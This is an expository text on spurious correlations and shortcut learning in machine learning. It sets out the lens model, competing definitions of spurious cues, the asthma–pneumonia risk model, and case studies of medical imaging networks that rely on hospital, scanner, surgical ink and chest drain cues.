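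Researchers fit two weighted sums to the same cases. One predicts the truth from the cues, and the other predicts the judge's answers from the same cues, as in the study of the auditors. The lens model equation, which Tucker (1964) put forward, then breaks down the judge's accuracy:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

In words, accuracy equals match times predictability times consistency, plus a remainder. All the letters stand for correlations:

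- r_a is accuracy, the correlation between the judge's answers and the truth.
- R_e is the predictability of the world, or how closely the truth follows the best weighted sum of the cues.
- R_s is the judge's consistency, or how closely the answers follow the judge's own weighted sum.
- G is the match between the two weighted sums. It is high when the judge's weights lead to much the same predictions as the world's.
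- C covers whatever both weighted sums leave out. It is above zero if, for example, the judge notices a useful sign that isn't on the researchers' list.

If C is zero, a doctor with a G of 0.9, an R_e of 0.8 and an R_s of 0.7 has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. If the doctor applied the same weights with perfect consistency, accuracy would rise to 0.72.

Kahneman and Klein describe a demonstration of this by Goldberg (1970). Twenty-nine clinicians used the results of a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum to each clinician's judgements and used it on new cases. The weighted sums were almost always more accurate than the clinicians whose judgements they were fitted to, because the weights stayed the same from case to case.

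*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008) combined lens studies of 249 task environments from 86 papers and found that people's judgements were fairly accurate on average. According to Kahneman and Klein, the same analysis showed that much of algorithms' advantage over people comes from consistency.

A trained classifier normally gives the same answer to the same input, so it has this advantage too. But consistency can't make up for a poor match. Suppose a model's answers follow a weighted sum perfectly, and that G is 0.9 and R_e is 0.8 at the hospital where it was trained. Its accuracy there is 0.72. If G falls to 0.2 at another hospital, accuracy falls to 0.16, even though the model is just as consistent.

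A judge who relies on one cue doesn't necessarily have a low G. If the other cues mostly agree with that cue, as they did in many of Şimşek's datasets, the judge can ignore them and still match the world's weights closely enough. A low R_s may mean either that the judge is erratic or that the judge consistently follows a rule that a weighted sum can't describe, as neural networks often do.

### Two conditions for trusting a quick judgement

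Few overseers will have the data to work out all these correlations. Kahneman and Klein offer a simpler check, developed for professionals' intuitions. They argue that an intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the person has had enough opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, so an experienced fire commander can learn the signs. Public information is unlikely to give similar warning of a change in a share's price, because the price would already reflect that information. The same person can also be an expert at some tasks and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging "hard" data such as unpaid customer bills but much worse at judging signs of fraud.

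Feedback can teach people when to rely on one cue. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto (2002) in which two groups judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. For one group, take-the-best gave the answer that counted as correct about 90 per cent of the time; for the other, a weighted sum of the cues did. With feedback, the first group's choices fit take-the-best more often over time, and the second group's fit it less often.

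But people can also learn the wrong thing from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor in the early twentieth century who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, then went on to the next patient without washing. The predictions came true because the doctor was spreading the disease. Seeing more patients would only have made the doctor more confident. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments where people learn false lessons like this "wicked".

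A model in training easily meets the condition about practice. It may see thousands or millions of examples, and it usually gets the correct answer to each one immediately. But this feedback is about the dataset, which may contain regularities that don't exist outside it. When the horse classifier answered "horse" because of a watermark, its answer matched the label, just as it would have if the classifier had recognised the horse. More photographs from the same source would have strengthened its reliance on the watermark. So even when a model has learned from a huge number of examples, an overseer still needs to know whether they came from an environment like the one where people will use the model.

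Kahneman and Klein also concluded that a person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is correct. A correct intuition feels the same as a mistaken one, and people tend to be confident when their information fits together well, even if it is flimsy and repetitive.

Many classifiers also attach a probability to their answers. A developer can compare this probability with how often the answers are right, which gives it an advantage over a feeling of confidence. But the comparison only covers the environment where the developer makes it. At the first of the two imaginary hospitals, a model that relied on the patient's position and gave each answer a probability of 90 per cent would be right 90 per cent of the time, so its probabilities would look accurate. At the second, it would still give each answer 90 per cent but would be right 55 per cent of the time.

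## What makes a predictive cue spurious?

At the imaginary hospital where only very sick patients lie down for an X-ray, a model that relied on the patient's position would be right 90 per cent of the time. Many researchers would still call position a spurious cue, but for different reasons, and a cue that is spurious under one definition may be acceptable under another.

### Is every link to a single word spurious?

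Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) give the strictest definition in *Competency Problems*. They hold that no single word in a language-understanding task should give any information about the answer. For example, if a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative is trained on equal numbers of each, exactly half of the reviews containing "amazing" should be positive, and the same should be true of every other word. In symbols, p(y | x) = 0.5, where x is the presence of one word and y is the label. They count any departure from 0.5 as a spurious correlation.

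Their reason is that meaning depends on how words combine. "Amazing" can appear in a sarcastic review or after "far from", so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. A model that does so has learned something about how reviewers tend to write, which isn't the same as understanding the review.

Gardner and colleagues also show how easily such links arise. Suppose the people building a dataset discard a share r of the negative examples that contain "amazing", because these seem unnatural, and replace them with fresh examples. The proportion of "amazing" examples that are positive then rises from a half to 1 / (2 − r), which is 67 per cent when r is 0.5. Collecting more examples in the same way doesn't lower this proportion, but it does make small imbalances easier to detect. A word that appears with one of two labels 52 per cent of the time looks like chance after 100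 appearances (0.4 standard errors from an even split), but not after 10,000 (4 standard errors).

They applied this test to SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. In this task, a model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A great many words, even "for" and "to", had detectable links to one of the answers. A model trained on SNLI had learned these links. When the researchers gave it only a single word, its probability for the linked answer was on average 8 to 15 percentage points higher for strongly linked words than for weakly linked ones.

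Even this definition depends on the purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a useful cue for sorting film reviews. It becomes a "red herring" only when the goal is a machine that understands how people express sentiment.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that links between words and labels differ in kind. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", for example, both "pizza" and "amazing" might be correlated with positive reviews. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as a criticism. Likewise, the review stays positive if "movie" replaces "pizza", but not if "greasy" replaces "amazing".

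Counting can't capture this difference, as a small example in the spirit of Eisenstein's shows. Suppose that out of 100 restaurant reviews, 40 praise the pizza, 10 criticise the pizza, 10 praise the sushi and 40 criticise the sushi. Then 80 per cent of the reviews containing "pizza" are positive, but swapping the word for "sushi" would never change the sentiment. Now suppose that four other sentences are equally common: "it was great", "it wasn't great", "it was disappointing" and "it wasn't disappointing". Half of the sentences with "great" are positive, and so are half of those with "wasn't". Both words pass Gardner and colleagues' test, but changing either one reverses the sentiment.

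Such a perfect balance would be extremely rare in real text, so the strict definition makes nearly every word spurious. An overseer therefore can't use it to tell a harmless link from a dangerous one. The balance is also hard to create artificially. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that evening out the labels for one word may skew them for others. Eisenstein concludes that somebody who knows the task has to decide which links are dangerous.

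How strongly a cue predicts the label doesn't determine whether it is spurious either. *FiLoRA* (2026) reports that in RAVDESS, a set of recordings of actors expressing emotions, superficial visual cues carried about as much information about the label as the actors' expressions did.

The statistical definition can still serve as a first filter. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) first looks for any textual pattern linked to a label, then discards patterns so common among the label's examples that they may be part of what the label means. In one standard collection of sentence pairs, the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appeared. But a link in the data doesn't show that a model uses the cue. Of ten cues that survived the filter, the language model BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. On a sentiment task, *UNMASK* found linked cues that the model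 didn't use at all, and training it to ignore them brought no benefit.

### Necessary and sufficient cues

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) make Eisenstein's intuition measurable in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*. They compare a film director's name with the word "not". Reviews that mention Spielberg may tend to be positive, but nobody needs the name to tell whether a review is favourable. A reader does need the "not" in "The differential will not grow" to tell that it contradicts an earlier statement that a sum grows over time.

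A word or title can become linked to a label through confounding or through its effect on meaning. A film's title might go with positive reviews because search engines return favourable reviews of famous films. "Not" affects the label directly by changing what the sentence means. Both can happen at once. People who are asked to write a contradicting sentence often just add "not" to the original, which links the word to contradiction more closely than its meaning alone would.

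To separate the two, Joshi and colleagues ask what would happen to the correct label if somebody changed the text. They use two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity, PN = P(Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y). Among cases that have the cue and the label, this is the chance that the label would change if we replaced the cue with something else.
- The probability of sufficiency, PS = P(Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y). Among cases that have neither the cue nor the label, this is the chance that adding the cue would produce the label.

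Here X is the cue, x is its present value and y is the label. Y(X = x) is the label the case would have if we set the cue to x. The spuriousness of a cue is 1 − PS.

In an invented example using film reviews, an editor changes each cue in 100 reviews that have both the cue and the label, and adds it to 100 reviews that have neither. Readers then judge every edited review afresh.

| Cue and label | Labels that change when the cue is replaced | Labels that change when the cue is added | PN | PS | Spuriousness |
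|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg", positive | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "not", negative | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| "the movie is brilliant", positive | 20 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The director's name is irrelevant to a movie review's sentiment, since it is neither necessary nor sufficient for determining it. The word "not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient, because its effect depends on what it negates. The sentence "The movie is brilliant" is nearly sufficient, but often unnecessary because the rest of the review is favourable too.

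Joshi and colleagues estimated the probability of necessity (PN) for three cues in real sentence pairs. They had a language model replace the cue in a random sample of 20 examples and judged the results themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap as a cue that the second sentence follows from the first, and 0 for punctuation. Word overlap means that the second sentence reuses the words of the first. The figures are approximate because the sample is small, but the gap between punctuation and the other two cues is large.

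These are averages, and individual cases can differ. Replacing the title "Titanic" normally leaves a review's sentiment unchanged, but it may change the sentiment of a review that describes another film as "on a similar level as Titanic". Joshi and colleagues admit that their definition is very strict if taken literally, because context can alter the effect of almost any phrase, so almost every cue is somewhat spurious. In practice, they suggest treating a cue as sound if its PS is high.

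Other researchers emphasize necessity. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a paper on programs that look for concepts inside a model, calls a feature spuriously correlated with a concept if it predicts the concept but isn't causally necessary for it. Applying that definition to the film reviews would largely reverse two verdicts, making "not" mostly acceptable and "the movie is brilliant" usually spurious. An overseer who reads that a cue is spurious therefore needs to know which of these properties it lacks.

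### Why an unchanged answer can be wrong

A common way to check for a spurious cue is an invariance test, in which a tester alters the cue and counts any change in the model's answer as a failure. This works for the director's name because the correct answer never depends on it.

With "not", the same test gives the wrong result. In the example above, replacing "not" changes the correct label of 60 reviews out of 100. A perfect model would change its answer for those 60 and appear to fail. A model that ignored "not" would never change its answer and would pass, even though it would now be wrong about those 60 reviews. As Joshi and colleagues put it, even an ideal model must rely on such a cue.

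The danger is that a model will treat "not" as sufficient evidence of a negative review and so misclassify one that says the film is "not bad at all". To detect this, a tester has to keep "not" and change the words around it, but the new words may be difficult for other reasons. Joshi and colleagues tested a version of RoBERTa on sentence pairs that share many words but in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. The model got 93.6 per cent right on pairs from the same collection as its training data, but only 56.2 per cent on HANS, a set of pairs designed to expose reliance on word overlap. HANS contains constructions that were rare in training, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", so some of the model's failures may reflect unfamiliar grammar.

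Ravuru and Srivastava avoid this problem by changing the wording while keeping the meaning. One language model rewrites the text without the suspect pattern, and another checks that the correct label hasn't changed. For instance, "The differential will not grow" could become "The differential will stay the same size". The correct answer is still "contradiction", so if the model becomes less confident in it, it was probably relying on the word "not". This method tests whether the model relies on a particular word, but not whether it understands negation.

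Treating every spurious cue as irrelevant can also make a model less accurate. Joshi and colleagues tried to erase two cues from a model's internal representation of text. One was word overlap, and the other was a double exclamation mark they had planted in the training data. Erasing the exclamation mark made little difference, but erasing word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on the harder pairs because the model needed to combine that information with other cues.

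### Cues that stop working

A further group of definitions compares the data a model learns from with the cases it meets in use. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* divides the input into core features, which the model is meant to use, and everything else. A cue is spurious if it meets two conditions:

- In training, p(y | core, cue) ≠ p(y | core). The cue adds information about the answer beyond what the core features provide.
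- In use, p(y | core, cue) = p(y | core). The cue adds nothing.

Suppose the core feature for predicting pneumonia is a shadow on the lung. At one imaginary hospital, among patients with a shadow, 90 per cent of those lying down and 60 per cent of those sitting up have pneumonia. At a second, 75 per cent of patients with a shadow have pneumonia, whether they are lying down or sitting up. Position is then a spurious cue for a model trained at the first hospital and used at the second, because it helps predict pneumonia only at the first.

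The definition comes with a proof that relying on such a cue makes predictions worse. If h is the model's prediction and h̄ is its average prediction for patients with the same core features, then in use

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

The left side is the model's average squared error. The first term on the right is the error it would have if we averaged out the effect of the cue, and the last term is the extra error from relying on it. At the second hospital, the model would give 0.90 to patients lying down and 0.60 to those sitting up, for an average squared error of 0.21. If it gave everyone 0.75, the error would be 0.1875. The difference is 0.0225, or 0.15 squared, because relying on position moves each prediction 0.15 away from the average.

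The same work includes a real case in which a model predicted which of two search programs would do better on a mathematical problem. Both programs consider only which of two values is lower, not by how much, so the researchers could stretch the values unevenly while keeping their order, without affecting either program. After the stretching, the model's R², the share of variation in the results that its predictions account for, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to cues that the stretching didn't change scored 0.45 both before and after. Some of the original 0.85 therefore came from information that had no bearing on how the programs worked.

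A model that learns such a cue isn't making a mistake by the standards of its training. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a simplified type of model, that relying on spurious correlations can improve performance on new data from the same source. The definition therefore needs to refer to the conditions of use.

But the definition excludes some cues that most people would call spurious. If the core features already determine the label in training, no other cue can add information, so none can meet the first condition. Yet a network may still rely on one, such as the water in the bird photographs, even when the bird itself always gives the right answer. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) covers this case by requiring only that the cue and the label be associated in training and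 independent in testing, regardless of the core features.

Both definitions assume that somebody has already decided what the core features are and where people will use the model. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* avoids part of this by comparing features with each other. One feature is a shortcut relative to another if the model relies on it more in error when the two conflict. By that definition, any model with some right and some wrong answers has at least one shortcut, provided that a perfectly reliable core feature exists. Finding a shortcut in this sense therefore shows little more than that the model makes mistakes.

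### The reasons researchers give

Most research on spurious correlations relies little on formal definitions. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, sorted the reasons 287 papers gave for calling a correlation spurious. A paper could give more than one reason.

| Reason | What a model should rely on | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to generalise | Correlations that hold in new data | 126 (44%) |
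| Irrelevance | Correlations that bear on the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harm | Correlations that do no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
| Unlikeness to human reasoning | Correlations that a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |

Only 12 papers, or 4 per cent, relied on the standard statistical definition, that a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. The counts depend on how the researchers read each paper, since many authors were vague about why they called a correlation spurious, but a few disputed cases couldn't account for the gap between 12 and 126.

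There are good reasons not to rely on the statistical definition alone. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the height of the tide and the brightness of the night, so the link between tides and brightness is spurious in the statistical sense. But the link is very stable, so someone might predict the tide fairly well from the brightness of the night.

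Each of the four reasons has its own weakness. Whether a cue is relevant depends on how someone has described the task. ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, has a category for a fish called the tench, and one picture in it shows a person holding up a catch. The person is irrelevant background if "tench" is the only label allowed, but essential if the task is to describe what is happening in the photograph.

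Whether a cue fails to generalise depends on the new data, which researchers rarely specify, so this test is less objective than it sounds. No correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so every cue would be spurious if it had to work everywhere. For example, a cue used by an image classifier might still work on photographs from another city but not on those from another continent.

The comparison with human reasoning assumes that we know how people do the task and that they all do it the same way, but some findings about visual perception differ substantially between societies. Developers may also want a system that avoids human errors or notices things that people miss. The studies of bail decisions suggest that even experienced people may rely on a questionable cue.

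A correlation can be real, and even hold up well in new data, but still be a bad cue because using it causes harm. Abusive messages online often target minority groups, so words for those groups do predict abuse. But a filter that relies on those words will also block harmless messages in which people call themselves gay or lesbian. Not every link to a sensitive characteristic does much harm. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 95 per cent of the people with blond hair are women, so a program that identifies hair colour tends to use gender as a cue. Researchers call that cue spurious, although Bell and Wang think it is unlikely to cause significant harm of the kind the filter does.

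When a model fails in an obvious way, all four reasons for calling a cue spurious may apply. Bell and Wang point out that someone could use any of them to criticize the pneumonia model that relied on a metal token in the scan. In other cases, only some of the reasons apply.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of its programs learned rules that people could read, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

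Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that treated asthma as a sign of low risk might therefore have sent home the patients who most needed to stay.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a new model on records of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. It used 46 facts about each patient and again predicted lower risk for those with asthma. This model adds up a separate score for each fact, along with scores for some pairs of facts, so the researchers could see the asthma score and remove or change it by hand.

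Some later accounts are more cautious about the explanation. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) states only that earlier and more intensive care "could be" the reason. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that if the model also had data on patients' care, it would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk. This is a prediction, not a reported result, but testing it would be a good check on the explanation. Adding care data wouldn't fully solve the practical problem, because a hospital deciding whether to admit someone doesn't yet know what care that person will receive.

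In an invented example, 5 per cent of pneumonia patients with asthma die under the usual hospital care, compared with 11 per cent of other patients. If doctors sent everyone home, 20 per cent of those with asthma and 12 per cent of the others would die. A model that gives patients with asthma a 5 per cent risk is correct under the usual care. But if a hospital relied on that figure to send 100 of them home, about 20 would die instead of 5.

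Whether asthma is a spurious cue here depends on the reason for calling it spurious. It is hard to call asthma irrelevant, since it is a lung disease and doctors would want to know about it. If the test is whether the model reasons as a doctor would, the answer depends on the doctor. A doctor thinking only about the disease would expect asthma to raise the risk, but one who knew how the hospital treated these patients might make the same prediction as the model.

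The asthma cue could pass a demanding test of generalisation and then fail in use. It should keep working on new patients, even at other hospitals, as long as those hospitals also give patients with asthma intensive care. It would stop working if a hospital used the model to withhold that care, and no set of past records would reveal this because the model's own advice would cause the change. The clearest objection to the cue is that it could harm patients, but that applies only when the model guides treatment. Caruana (2022) describes the original model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it. An insurer that wants to forecast deaths under existing care needs the 5 per cent figure.

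The formal definitions also fit this case poorly. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) calls the hospital's treatment policy a confounding factor. But a confounder, strictly defined, would have to cause both the asthma and the survival, and here asthma led to the treatment, which led to survival. Asthma was one of the causes of the better outcomes, so the link isn't spurious in the statistical sense. It doesn't fit the definition based on core features either, because asthma would still be predictive after the hospital changed its practice, although in the invented figures it would then predict worse outcomes instead of better ones.

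Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, argue that the fault lay in how people wanted to use the model. It had learned to predict how likely patients were to survive with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know how likely they were to survive if sent home. The researchers who built a 1997 version had stated their assumption that the two probabilities would be similar for low-risk patients, but this was false for patients with asthma.

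This seems the most useful reading for an overseer, because it identifies what has to change. Setting the asthma score to zero, as *Interpretability, Then What?* does, makes the model treat these patients as average. That is safer than treating them as low risk, but it still doesn't estimate their risk if they were sent home, which would be well above average in the invented figures.

Lasko and colleagues also argue that a cue can be legitimate even if it reflects how a hospital works. Radiologists want to know who ordered a scan and why, and pathologists want to know what led to a biopsy. If a model can infer such things, Lasko and colleagues see no reason why it shouldn't use them to improve its performance. These practices vary between hospitals, but removing every cue that reflects them could take away much of the information that made the model accurate.

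The 1990s team could have corrected the asthma problem, even in its most accurate models, which were neural networks. It decided against using those networks on patients because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Caruana and colleagues suggest that if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. In their own model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk. They suspected that intensive treatment was the cause here too, and said they would remove or edit those scores if further investigation confirmed this.

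## How have medical AI models been caught using the wrong cue?

People found the asthma cue because they could read the model's rules. Most medical AI now uses neural networks to analyze images, and nobody can read those networks in the same way. Researchers have caught them relying on wrong cues by testing them at other hospitals, altering the images, or going through their mistakes one at a time. The cues came from how the images were taken, what a clinician had already decided, or who the patients were. The best-known cases date from 2018 to 2021 and involve networks that are small by today's standards, but studies from 2025 and 2026 found one of the same faults in large pretrained models.

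### Traces of how the image was taken

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe the pneumonia model that learned to identify hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2 per cent of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labels also included cases that a radiologist had mentioned only as possible pneumonia.

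The researchers got an AUC of 0.861 by ranking the X-rays only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images. A network trained on both hospitals' images reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals. It scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone, because knowing the hospital doesn't help when every patient comes from the same one. At the third hospital system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815. The 0.931 was misleading, since the network did about as well in Indiana as it did within either of its own hospitals.

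A second network, trained to name the hospital, was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heatmaps often highlighted the metal token that technicians put in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But when the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95 per cent certainty, so painting out the token would probably have changed very little.

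This evidence doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue, so Zech and colleagues varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia in the training data. Each training set had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641 respectively. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the Indiana scores are imprecise, but the gap appeared in all four training sets with unequal rates.

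A model can learn the wrong cue even when all its data comes from one hospital. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1 against 32.8 per cent), and a network could tell the two departments' X-rays apart without error. The researchers discovered only afterwards, by looking through the images, that it could do so because the departments used different makes of scanner and the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

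The COVID-19 detectors of 2020 had an even easier cue, because many developers took their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical such dataset, with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources then predicted the disease perfectly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast were each linked to the label in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

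DeGrave (2024) reports in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* that the detectors reached an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from their own sources but between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from elsewhere, losing roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Nine other network designs also lost accuracy. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, image edges and arrows from the published figures. To check the maps, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. This moved the predictions in the expected direction, and by more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

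The drop remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They did this to test whether the drop occurred because "positive" meant visible signs of disease in one dataset and only a positive laboratory test in the other.

Even the lower scores probably overstate how well the detectors recognize the disease. In both datasets, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images, so a detector could score well by using position. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the performance came from genuine signs of the disease, and warned that testing a detector at another hospital can fail to reveal a shortcut that also exists there.

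In the third case, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019, *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*) trained a network to detect fractures in hip X-rays, and it reached an AUC of 0.78. Other models could identify the scanner (1.00), its manufacturer (0.98) and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79) from the same images. To test how much the fracture score depended on this kind of information, the researchers retested the network with comparison images without fractures, chosen to resemble the fracture cases in other respects.

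| What the two groups had in common | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All recorded patient traits, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Patient traits and hospital variables, including the scanner | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the network did no better than guessing. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on detecting shortcuts in medical images, misreports this case. It says scanner identity predicted fractures perfectly, but the perfect score was for recognising the scanner. Badgeley and colleagues showed that the network depended on some mixture of patient and hospital variables, but they did not measure how much the scanner contributed.

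Part of that mixture is good evidence, since older people and people who have just fallen do break more hips. But the doctor reading the X-ray usually knows these facts already and may count them twice. The researchers simulated this by combining the network's output with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The combination scored 0.84, against 0.86 for a model trained on the images and details together, so double counting lowered the score slightly in this simulation.

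They also ran the matching test on another team's hip-fracture network, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. The test was easier to pass because there were fewer variables to match on, but the result still suggests that a network can learn to detect a fracture from the bone, given suitable images.

### The hospital's signature in large pretrained models

Much recent work in pathology starts from a foundation model, a large model trained on huge numbers of images that others can use to build diagnostic tools. The model turns each image of stained tissue into a list of numbers, and similar tissue should get similar numbers. But laboratories use different stains and scanners, so an image's appearance also depends on where it was made.

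de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 small patches of tissue from five kinds of cancer and five medical centres. For every patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar numbers. They then divided the number of neighbours with the same cancer by the number from the same centre. If 30 neighbours shared the cancer and 40 shared the centre, for instance, this "robustness index" would be 0.75. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, with 1.2. Another, Phikon-v2, scored 0.74. A simple classifier using its numbers named the right centre for 99.3 per cent of patches and the right cancer for 83 per cent.

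A model can contain information about the hospital without that information affecting a diagnosis, so de Jong and colleagues examined the mistakes of a classifier that gives each image patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours. If the hospital made no difference, about one in five of the neighbours that led to a wrong label would come from the same hospital as the patch, but the share was higher for all ten models. For Phikon-v2, the closest of these misleading neighbours came from the same hospital more than 95 per cent of the time.

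The test was fairly artificial. The five cancers came from five different organs, so the classifier could succeed by recognising the organ, which pathologists don't need help with. Also, a classifier that learns how to weight each number might learn to ignore the ones that reflect the hospital, at least if its training data didn't link hospitals to diagnoses.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports a similar result from a larger study, which Kömen and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. They evaluated 20 pathology models and found that none was fully robust to differences between centres. Models trained on more data tended to do better (a correlation of 0.69). Standardising the stain colours and adjusting the models' numbers to remove the centre's influence did not eliminate the drops in accuracy between centres, even when the team combined the two corrections. Such a fault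 matters more in a foundation model than in a single detector because, as *SHORTKIT-ML* points out, it can spread to many of the tools people build on that model.

### Traces of a clinician's earlier judgement

Before removing a suspicious mole, a doctor may mark the skin around it with violet surgical ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how the ink affected a melanoma detector already approved for medical use in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, before and after inking the skin. The detector wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 harmless moles without ink and 58 with it. When the researchers cropped the inked pictures down to the mole, the number fell to 3.

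The network caught 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it, so the harm came from false alarms. The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922 because ink raised the scores of harmless moles and melanomas alike, leaving their ranking mostly intact. But the higher scores put many harmless moles above the threshold for a positive result. In a clinic that inks some moles and not others, the ranking would get worse too.

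The researchers suggest that melanomas in the training pictures had ink beside them more often than harmless moles did. That is plausible, since doctors use ink to mark moles that worry them, but the experiment did not examine the training pictures and shows only that the network responds to ink. The network also did better on the cropped pictures than on the ones that never had ink, so something else around the moles, or the framing, may also have caused false alarms.

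The evidence on rulers is less clear. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, digitally added the measuring scales of six manufacturers to pictures of 130 moles. Without a scale, a commercial network correctly cleared 87.9 per cent of the harmless ones. Four of the scales reduced this to between 0 and 43.9 per cent, where 0 means the network called every harmless mole a melanoma. The other two made no significant difference. Perhaps doctors more often measure moles that look dangerous, and the network had learned the link from particular brands of scale. But the network might also have been confused by an unfamiliar object, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

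Chest drains are the clearest example of a cue left by treatment. Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a tube to release the air trapped around it, and the tube is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues had a radiologist review the errors of a network trained on the NIH's chest X-rays. Many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked every collapsed lung in the test set and found drains in 80 per cent of them. The network's AUC was 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 matched the published result for this kind of network and did not show this difference.

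The researchers compared different patients and did not erase drains from any images, so some of the gap may reflect other differences between treated and untreated lungs. They also found an easier way to notice the problem. A standard clustering program, which groups images by the network's internal values, produced one group with few errors, where 84 per cent of the collapsed lungs had drains, and one with many errors, where 17 per cent did. A person still has to look at the groups and recognise that drains separate them.

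Ink appears in an image because a dermatologist has already judged the mole worrying, and a drain appears because a doctor has already found the collapsed lung. A model that relies on either is repeating the expert's decision, so its score on old images includes some of the expert's skill. If the model is used before an expert examines the patient, the ink or drain won't be there yet. A model that detects drains would therefore do best with patients whose doctors already know about the collapsed lung and worst with untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

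Testing at another hospital is a weak safeguard here, because doctors everywhere use drains. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 of cues that "may exist everywhere" and still make a model useless in practice. Drains still predict the label at new hospitals but are the wrong cue for the decision, much like the prosecution's request in the London bail courts. Drains would be a reasonable cue for someone who only wanted to count the collapsed lungs in an archive.

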